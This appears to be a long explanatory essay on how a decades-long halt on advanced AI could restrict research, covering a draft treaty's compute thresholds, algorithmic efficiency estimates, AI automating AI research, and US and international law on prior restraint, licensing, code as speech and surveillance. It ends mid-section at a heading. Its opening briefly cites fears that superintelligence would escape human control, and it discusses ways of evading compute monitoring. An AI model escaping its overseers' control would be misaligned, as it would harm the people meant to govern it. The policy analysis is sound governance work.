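# Enforcing limits on AI research: prepublication review, licensing, classification and monitoring, and what they cost in civil liberties

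## Why would a halt restrict AI research, and what would it have to control?

A halt is an agreed stop to the development of more capable general-purpose AI systems, and it might last for decades. Those who propose one mostly fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they expect would escape human control and might cause human extinction. Most plans for a halt begin by restricting computers, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a handful of factories. Some plans also restrict research on AI methods.

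A limit on research restricts what scientists may study, tell a colleague or publish, whereas a limit on chips falls mainly on companies that own data centres. Governments have tried limits on research in nuclear physics, cryptography and the life sciences, but none has yet imposed one on AI as part of a halt.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict both AI research and the computing used to train models. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for a halt. The treaty would bind a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. Runs between 10^22 and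 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who would then monitor them, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, because anyone can download many of these models from the internet.

The draft would also require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to register the hardware and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. The ban on training would start slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest training runs anywhere have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

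### Why a limit on computing power weakens

AI capability comes from computation, data and algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Over the same period, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. A cap on computation does not stop this algorithmic progress, which gives the same capability for less computation or more capability for the same computation.

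Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several. One, covering 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, implies that developers could match an earlier result with half the computation after about 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval for the halving time that runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. Another, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, gives a factor of 3.2 a year after correcting for cheaper hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a factor of 3, the bottom of that range.

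Even a factor of 3 makes the treaty's thresholds obsolete fairly quickly. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At half the peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second. They reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, and 10^24, where the ban begins, in about two years. The drafters picked 16 partly because someone with an unregistered cluster could cross the lower threshold in a week but would find the upper one impractical to reach.

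Suppose that algorithms become ten times as efficient. A model that used to take 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^23, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 73 days. That tenfold gain would take about two years and one month if efficiency triples each year, or less than seven months if it grows sixtyfold each year. Even at the slower rate, the same chips could train the model in three days after five years of a halt.

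Gains of this size do occur. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which trained for 2.8 million chip-hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and chip-hours are only a rough measure of FLOP. Computation still seems to matter, since DeepSeek's chief executive named the American ban on advanced chips as the company's real problem.

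Governments could lower the thresholds, and the draft allows for it, but each cut brings smaller machines under supervision. A little over three years of threefold annual progress would put the two-year job within reach of a single H100 running for one year, and MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try. Their argument for restricting research is therefore partly about civil liberties, since limiting what some thousands of specialists may study would let the state avoid monitoring everyone's computer. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and the trade is worthwhile only if the restriction stays narrow.

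Steady progress is easier to handle, since regulators could lower a threshold on a schedule to match it. Scher and colleagues point out that some advances come suddenly and with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A quite different approach to AI might also succeed with few chips, and a regime based on counting chips would not detect it.

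### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft treaty covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification of the treaty. Two of its four categories concern software. One is better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the computation required. The other is methods for training across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the thresholds. The two hardware categories are advances in making AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones.

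The draft leaves research on specific applications unrestricted, and encourages it, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. These applications include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but the state must monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research must stop, and no state may assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in one of them would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

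The scope of the ban is still undecided. The draft does not define "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically", and its authors have said they do not yet have good answers about the article's details. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, discusses how to enforce such a ban but deliberately does not address what it should cover.

The boundary is hard to draw because methods developed for narrow uses are easily put to general ones. The transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation. Byte-pair encoding, which language models now rely on to split text into pieces, also entered the field through a translation paper, in 2016. A reviewer who went by stated purpose would have approved both as application-specific, while one who blocked any method that might work elsewhere would have stopped them and a large part of machine learning.

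### How much computing power the research needs

If algorithmic research needed large clusters, controls on chips would restrict it without anyone having to supervise researchers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, all of them in pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

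About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s. A cap on total operations at the level of OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, would also have allowed about half. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, which is twice Barnett's cap of 8.

The transformer took less computation than most of the innovations. All the experiments in the original paper came to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Sixteen H100s would run the same experiments in about 42 minutes. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations. Many of these produce a mathematically identical result more efficiently, so a few short passes are enough to test them. Some still need many chips at once. The experiments behind ZeRO, a technique for large-scale training, used negligible computation but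 ran on hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so under the treaty its inventors would have had to work in a registered facility.

These estimates could be off in either direction. Papers seldom report failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale often appear elsewhere, and closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish much of what they find, so real research has used more computation than the catalogue shows. But researchers under a cap would find ways to use less. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett still concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

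Evidence from outside MIRI makes chip limits look more useful than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The researchers replaced individual improvements in a small transformer with older alternatives and measured the change in computation needed for the same performance. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together raised it by less than a factor of ten.

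The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data. For somebody limited to 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be 20-fold. They infer that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

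That inference needs some care because the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the large figures come from extrapolating far beyond that size. The 3,360-fold gain also applies at only 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 unregistered H100s can perform in under ten days. Past advances of this kind would therefore have produced large gains on hardware that the treaty does not restrict. Future advances may prove useful only at much larger scales, which the treaty would block.

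*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the disagreement in two formulas. Let C be capability, T the training computation and A the quality of the algorithms. In the conventional model, C = A × T, so doubling A doubles capability at any scale. In an extreme model of scale-dependence, C = min(A, T) × T, so once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until computation catches up. Under that model, a firm cap on T would eventually make further research pointless. The paper accepts the finding of Gundlach's team but suggests another explanation, that researchers may have produced algorithms that favour large scale because their computing budgets kept growing. Under a halt that incentive would reverse, and talented people would look for whatever works on small machines. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity.

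Both results probably hold, for different stages of the work. Trying a new idea takes little compute, but proving it at full scale takes a lot. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then scale poorly, so a group trying to push the frontier would need more chips and become easier to detect. For early experiments, Scher knows of no detection method that could reliably find every cluster of about 8 H100s in the world. Controls on chips would hardly affect a few people with a machine of that size. The remaining options are to control the people themselves or what they write down and share.

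### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues offer rough counts of the people a restriction might have to cover.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to developing frontier models | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; one laboratory head's guess was under 150 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
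| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimate without a stated method |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site; students of a popular online course |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Which row matters depends on whom a government is trying to stop. A secret state project to build a frontier model would want people from the top two rows, and others would notice if they disappeared from public life. The draft treaty's measures, which include interviews and employment tracking, look practical for a group that size. A group pursuing a new approach on ordinary hardware could be small (the transformer paper had eight authors), and its members could come from any row.

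Much of the effect might come from the law itself, before any inspector acts, because most researchers want legal jobs and most investors want legal investments. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If efficiency growth slowed in the same proportion, which nobody has shown, a tenth of the effort would lengthen the time needed for a tenfold gain from two years to about 21. On that assumption, even imperfect enforcement could delay progress by decades. It would still have to deal with people the ban does not deter, and guard against a sudden advance by one of them.

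### AI systems as researchers

These counts assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but none of it ran without people. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models rated them, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the upward trend.

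METR, an outside research group that had extensive access to the company, reached a similar conclusion in its newer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company had told investors it "may imminently meet".

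In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude matched skilled humans at running well-specified experiments, but that the humans were still better at choosing which goals to pursue.

How much AI research AI can do itself is the least settled of the facts that bear on a halt. When Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty in 2025, they thought that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research substantially, and they left people largely free to run existing models. That premise no longer held in 2026. In August of that year, Barnett warned that restrictions on human researchers would become far less effective once AI can automate their work. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and anyone who has its files can copy it. The threat of prison can deter the person who starts the program, but one such person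 might then command the labour of a whole research group.

Scher sees an offsetting benefit in that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. If most restricted research ran through AI models in declared data centres, inspectors could look for it there without reading researchers' correspondence. Researchers would still lose some privacy, because a record of what an AI system did also shows what somebody asked it to do.

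### Where control could act, and how to judge it

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on research, from whistleblower channels to automated review of code. Four instruments, all with a history outside AI, restrict researchers' freedom most directly, each at a different stage of research. Licensing bars anyone from working in the field without individual permission, which an authority can refuse, condition or withdraw. Under monitoring, officials or their software search researchers' messages and calls for signs of restricted work. Classification makes a finding a state secret that only people with security clearance may have. Prepublication review requires an author to submit a paper to an authority that can delay, edit or forbid it.

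One of the three tests for comparing these instruments is intrusiveness, the burden on researchers, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. It depends on how many people an instrument covers, how far it reaches into their work and private lives, how often it flags lawful work by mistake, and how much lawful work people abandon out of fear. The same rule can impose very different burdens when it applies to ten million programmers rather than 5,000 laboratory employees.

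An instrument's effectiveness is the share of restricted work it would stop beyond what a legal ban and chip controls would stop on their own. Prepublication review, for instance, would not stop restricted work at a company that never meant to publish, however strict the reviewers were. The hard cases are those described above, namely a small team with eight H100s, a state that hides its own programme, and an AI system that does the research itself.

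Openness to political abuse is how easily a government could use an instrument against critics, rivals or disfavoured groups while appearing to enforce the halt. It can be high even where the everyday burden is light, for example if nearly everyone receives a licence but an official can revoke it without giving reasons. Secrecy increases it because outsiders cannot check decisions they cannot see. A vague definition of the offence also increases it, particularly if the enforcing body can redefine restricted research as it goes.

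## Which rights are at stake, and when may a government limit them?

The four instruments restrict different liberties, some of which the law protects far more strongly than others. Prepublication review and classification restrict the freedom to publish, monitoring intrudes on private communication, and licensing limits the freedom to practise an occupation. Any of the four can narrow the freedom to inquire, that is, to choose a question and investigate it. A halt might also limit whom researchers work with and where they travel, for instance if a government barred them from joining a laboratory in a country outside the treaty.

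The main protections come from the US Constitution, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and two 1966 United Nations treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR).

| Liberty | US Constitution | International law |
|---|---|---|
| To publish | First Amendment, strongly | ICCPR article 19 |
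| To inquire | First Amendment for reading and discussion; no settled right to experiment | ICESCR article 15(3); EU Charter article 13 |
| To communicate privately | Fourth Amendment | ICCPR article 17 |
| To practise an occupation | Due process, weakly | ICESCR article 6; EU Charter article 15 |
| To associate | First Amendment | ICCPR article 22 |
| To travel abroad | Due process, weakly | ICCPR article 12 |

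American law matters most in practice because many of the leading AI companies are American and US courts have decided the cases closest to the question of limiting AI research.

### Publishing a finding and performing an experiment

The First Amendment protects scientific speech as well as political speech, and that includes publishing a finding. Performing an experiment is conduct, which governments routinely restrict, and laws already limit experiments involving human subjects, animals, dangerous pathogens and radioactive material. The Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to experiment.

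When a law restricts conduct that also expresses an idea, such as burning a draft card, judges apply a fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary. If the regulation is related to expression, judges must be more demanding, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

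A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would probably pass the lenient test, because it applies regardless of what the researcher hopes to learn and the feared harm comes from the trained model. A ban on testing new training methods with tiny models is harder to classify, because the experiment itself is not dangerous and the government objects to what people will learn from it. A challenger could argue that such a ban targets ideas. No court has settled this question, but the claim to a right to experiment remains weaker than the claim to a right to publish.

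Claims based on the right to pursue an occupation or to travel abroad are also weak. US judges generally uphold limits on a profession that have some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and the Supreme Court has upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba that served foreign policy. A government could therefore bar a researcher from taking a job more easily than from publishing.

### When a court may forbid publication

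A prior restraint stops speech before it occurs, whereas ordinary criminal law punishes the speaker afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that allowed judges to shut down a scandalous newspaper. The Court called preventing such restraints the chief purpose of the First Amendment's guarantee of a free press. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

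Forty years later the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, four days after hearing the arguments. In an unsigned opinion of only a few sentences, it held that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints.

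The famous standard comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The majority needed those two votes, and later judges have treated the phrase as the test. On a natural reading, "surely" excludes a mere possibility, "direct" excludes a long chain of decisions by other people, and "immediate" excludes a danger years away. "Irreparable" is the easiest part for a government to prove about a scientific method, since nobody can take it back once others have read it.

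Justice William Brennan thought a government needed proof of a harm comparable to endangering a ship already at sea before it could block publication, and he rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture". He assumed, for the sake of argument, that a government might suppress information in peacetime if publishing it would set off a nuclear holocaust. Supporters of a halt think superintelligence is a comparable danger. A federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but judges have no similar precedent for AI.

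White's own opinion is more favourable to a government. White objected to a ban "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", and no statute authorised the ban Nixon's lawyers wanted. A halt would presumably rest on a statute, with findings by Congress about the danger. White also pointed out that a newspaper could win its case against a ban and still face prosecution after publishing. The threat of prosecution would deter some AI researchers from publishing, but prosecuting those who published anyway would not make their methods secret again.

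A statute would be necessary in any case. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no federal agency now has the authority to require government approval of AI models or to classify AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it regulates matters of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its AI reporting rules, exists to secure supplies for national defence and is poorly suited to banning publication.

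### What a licensing scheme must contain

Under a licensing scheme, speakers must ask permission before they speak. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned films. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, tested Maryland's censorship law by refusing to submit a film to the state's censors. The film was unobjectionable, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the state's procedure and set out what a lawful one would need.

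The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the work. Any restraint before a judge rules must last only as long as sound procedure requires, and a court must then reach a final decision promptly. In a later film case, the U.S. Supreme Court found 50 to 57 days of administrative review too long. Other rulings require officials to apply clear standards, because officials with unlimited discretion can suppress opinions they dislike without admitting it.

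A fair and fast procedure may not be enough to justify censoring scientific papers. Freedman's case was about obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, and the censors needed time to decide whether a film was obscene. Brennan refused to apply the *Freedman* rules to the Pentagon Papers because everyone agreed that the First Amendment covered those documents. Mark and Scher place approval of AI models under *Freedman* and classification of research under the stricter Pentagon Papers standard. Prepublication review of AI papers seems to fall under both, so reviewers would need a fair and fast procedure, and they would also need proof of grave and imminent harm to ban a paper permanently.

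### Strict scrutiny, intermediate scrutiny and future harm

Laws that punish speech afterwards, or restrict it without requiring permission, face one of two other tests. Judges apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out certain topics or views. The government must then show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, meaning one that restricts neither much more nor much less speech than the interest requires, and few laws survive. Laws that are neutral about content face intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements would face strict scrutiny, while a ban on broadcasting any such announcements after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny.

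A law against publishing better ways to train AI restricts papers based on their subject, so courts would probably apply strict scrutiny. Preventing human extinction is as compelling an interest as a government could have. It would be harder for the government to show that the danger is real and that this restriction is needed to prevent it.

*Holder* is the best precedent for a government in that position. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American advocacy group, and other plaintiffs wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. They said they would help only with lawful activities, but federal law made it a crime to give such organisations "material support", including training and expert advice. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law as it applied to this teaching by six votes to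 three, although it accepted that the law regulated speech because of its content.

The majority deferred to Congress and the State Department on the facts. It reasoned that on national security the government must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence" and need not prove every connection before acting. In its view, a terrorist group might use negotiations to buy time, and help with peaceful work could free resources for violence. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the government had not shown that the ban on this teaching served its purpose. Mark and Scher infer that preventing a speculative future harm can count as a compelling interest, and they expect the argument to work better for AI-assisted biological weapons than for loss of control over AI.

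That inference is reasonable, but *Holder* is a narrow ruling. The two organisations had already killed thousands of people, whereas the main danger that a halt is meant to prevent is a prediction. More importantly, the law covered only speech made to designated foreign groups, under their direction or in coordination with them. The majority expressly said it was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the speech benefited terrorists, and it did not extend its reasoning to domestic organisations. Publishing a paper for anyone to read is independent speech. *Holder* gives some support to the draft treaty's bans on teaching or supervising an illegal foreign project, but almost none to its ban on assisting prohibited research by publishing.

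### Bernstein, Junger and computer code

AI researchers often release programs along with their papers, so it matters whether source code counts as speech. Source code is the text of a program, written in a language people can read. Software called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros a machine executes.

In the 1990s, American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon or a sensitive commodity. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department said he needed a licence to export either one. Posting the code online counted as an export because foreigners could read it. The department later conceded that its rules did not restrict the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal trial judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech.

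In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The judges compared cryptographers who write code to mathematicians who use equations, and rejected the argument that code loses protection because a computer can run it. They then applied *Freedman* to the licensing rules. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, which the judges called "boundless" discretion. The rules set a 90-day limit, but it no longer applied if officials referred an application to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The panel also found evidence that cryptographers were already censoring themselves. It did not decide whether the danger of strong encryption could justify a ban, because the government never argued that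 the case met the Pentagon Papers standard.

The victory did not last as a precedent, because on 30 September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges ordered a new hearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back in 2000 without rehearing it. In 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake, to challenge the new rules (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). By then, according to Bernstein (2003) in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, a government lawyer had told the judge that officials would not enforce several parts of those rules.

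Lawyers can still cite the panel's reasoning, but the opinion binds no court, even in California, where many AI companies are based. The trial judge's earlier rulings do not bind other judges either.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code online for a course on computers and the law. Officials allowed the export of a printed chapter that contained the code but required a licence for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, as it protects a musical score that most people cannot read. That ruling remains in force and binds courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Judges would take the code's practical function into account under intermediate scrutiny, but the government must still show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce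 them. The court did not decide whether the export rules met this test, because the government had just changed them, so the ruling leaves open how much regulation the First Amendment allows.

### Algorithms and model weights

Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run AI models, but probably not the models' weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that a model learns in training. People write algorithms in readable languages, teach them to others and argue about them. Nobody discusses a model's weights one by one, and the weights' purpose is to direct a machine.

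The conclusion about algorithms is sound, and for research papers it hardly depends on the code cases, because a description in English and equations is speech on any view. Mark and Scher suggest that courts may protect company research less than university research. That is doubtful if they mean the lower protection for commercial speech, which mainly covers advertising and other offers to do business. A company's technical report is not an advertisement merely because the company hopes to profit from the research.

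Their argument about weights is weaker. They liken weights to object code and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the panel expressed no opinion on it because Snuffle did not involve any. Weights may also count as speech, since researchers publish them so that colleagues can study how a model works and check results. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the creation and sharing of information as speech, even though the information was data from pharmacies' prescription records. Still, a government could probably defend limits on releasing weights under the intermediate test. Mark and Scher list several cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software because of what the software does, including restrictions on files for making guns.

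### Searches and private communications

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of "persons, houses, papers, and effects". To get a warrant, officials must show a judge probable cause, meaning a factual basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime, and must specify where they will search and what they will seize. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the amendment has also protected conversations that people reasonably expect to be private, including telephone calls. Protection is weaker for records that customers give to a company, such as the numbers they dial. The Supreme Court limited that exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history.

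If restricted research were a crime, officials with evidence against a particular researcher could get a warrant for that person's email. Scanning every AI researcher's messages to find suspects would be much harder to defend, because it resembles the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment's drafters wanted to abolish. Surveillance statutes also regulate such searches. Officials can physically inspect certain closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, without a warrant, and a court might treat a registered AI data centre the same way. The amendment restricts only the government, so an AI company that monitors its own staff does not violate it unless the company is acting for the government.

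### International tests

Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information", which covers reading and asking as well as publishing. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence. International bodies usually judge a restriction in steps. It must be based on a published law precise enough for people to follow (legality) and serve an accepted aim such as national security or public health. It must also be necessary, meaning no milder measure would work, and its benefit must justify the burden (proportionality).

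In a 2011 general comment, the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the ICCPR, said that a state restricting speech must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. The committee also considered it generally inappropriate to apply official secrecy laws to information about scientific progress. Its general comments are influential but not binding. States may suspend some ICCPR rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but the committee expects such measures to be temporary, which makes them poorly suited to a halt on AI research that lasts for decades.

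Article 15(3) of the ICESCR goes further than American law on experiments, because it obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". But in 2020 the committee that oversees the covenant also endorsed precaution when research may cause unacceptable harm and certainty is lacking. This endorsement supports the case for a halt more than anything in the Pentagon Papers opinions. Article 13 of the EU Charter declares scientific research "free of constraint", but Article 52 permits limits that have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate.

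These guarantees would bind the two leading members of the proposed coalition differently. Of the two covenants, the United States has ratified only the ICCPR and China only the ICESCR. The United States declared that the ICCPR's main provisions do not take effect in its courts without further legislation, so an American researcher would rely mostly on the Constitution.

### A paper on training AI ten times more cheaply

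Suppose Congress has passed a law to carry out the draft treaty. A university researcher in Ohio finds a way to train general-purpose models with a tenth of the usual computation. The researcher has tested the method on small models, using eight H100s, and wants to publish a paper and the code.

If the government asked a judge to forbid the paper, it would probably lose. It could easily show that publication was irreversible, but it would struggle to meet the other parts of the standard, including immediate damage to the nation. A reader would still have to obtain chips and train a model, and many methods that succeed in small experiments fail at scale. If this one worked, 16 unregistered H100s could train a model to match a 10^24 FLOP model in about 73 days, but the new model would still be weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download.

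A second tenfold gain would cut the 73 days to about a week, and a third would cut it to less than a day. The danger accumulates over many papers, but a judge would have to rule on one at a time. Under the Pentagon Papers standard, the government might lose every case until one more paper was enough to cause a disaster. The government's best response would be evidence that a particular dangerous capability lay just beyond what people could train on unregistered chips.

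Compulsory review would not avoid the problem. Reviewers could hold the paper briefly, but checking a claim of tenfold savings might take weeks of experiments, and courts have found 50 days too long for reviewing a film. Reviewers would then have to convince a judge. The draft's phrase "materially advance toward ASI" gives officials a lot of discretion. A numerical threshold, such as a cut of more than half in training computation, would be easier to defend, though authors and reviewers would still argue over how to measure the saving.

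A law that punished the researcher after publication would have a better chance, because strict scrutiny does not require immediate harm. The researcher would argue that the government could lower the computing thresholds instead. The government could answer that this would eventually mean supervising home computers, and it might ask for the deference the justices showed in *Holder*. The outcome is uncertain because *Holder* did not cover independent speech.

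A federal court in Ohio would have to follow *Junger* and treat the code as speech. The government might still be allowed to restrict the code because of what it does, but this would achieve little if the paper remained available, because a competent programmer or an AI system could probably rewrite the code from the paper's description.

A rule forbidding the experiment itself would be the easiest to defend in an American court but the hardest to enforce, because inspectors cannot reliably find the small computing clusters used for such experiments. Officials could search a laboratory or a researcher's email with a warrant, but they would first need a reason to suspect that researcher.

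A European court would look more closely than an American court at the ban on the experiment, because the EU Charter protects research as well as speech. It might also be more willing to accept a partial limit on the paper. Under a proportionality test, the government would have to explain why it could not delay publication for a fixed period, or let the researcher publish the result without the recipe. Withholding only the recipe is milder than suppressing the whole paper, but the researcher could still report that a tenfold saving is possible, and every competitor would then know that the method is worth looking for.

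## What has review before publication achieved in the life sciences?

In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two journals publish the results of two bird flu studies without key methods. Three months later, it recommended publishing both papers in full. Since then, the US government has tried to control dangerous biological research mostly by deciding which experiments to fund, and has left decisions about publication largely to journals.

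The concern is dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also be used to do serious harm. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes how attention turned to publications after 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Early in 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for rodents had reported adding a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many mice, including immunised ones, and some readers feared that the technique would work on smallpox. In 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their potential benefit. The next year the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise it on dual-use research.

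### What is mandatory

Little of this amounts to mandatory prepublication review. The editors' guidelines are voluntary. The board can only advise, and Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that it had no legal power to stop or change the bird flu papers. Federal policies on dual-use research bind scientists as a condition of funding. They apply to proposals and continuing projects, and a laboratory that takes no federal money can ignore most of them.

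The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists these funding rules alongside federal regulation of "select agents", a set of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The select agent rules also apply to private laboratories, but they govern who may hold the agents and how to handle them, and do not restrict publication of the resulting papers.

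Mandatory prepublication review applies to classified research, which officials must clear before release. It also applies under export control when a government treats sending a manuscript abroad as an export, as the Dutch government did in 2012. It applies in part to federal grants whose terms limit how scientists may share results. Otherwise, an American biologist can publish an alarming result if a journal accepts it.

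Funding conditions also avoid most of the constitutional problems that a ban on publishing papers would raise, because declining to fund an experiment does not forbid anyone to speak.

### The bird flu papers

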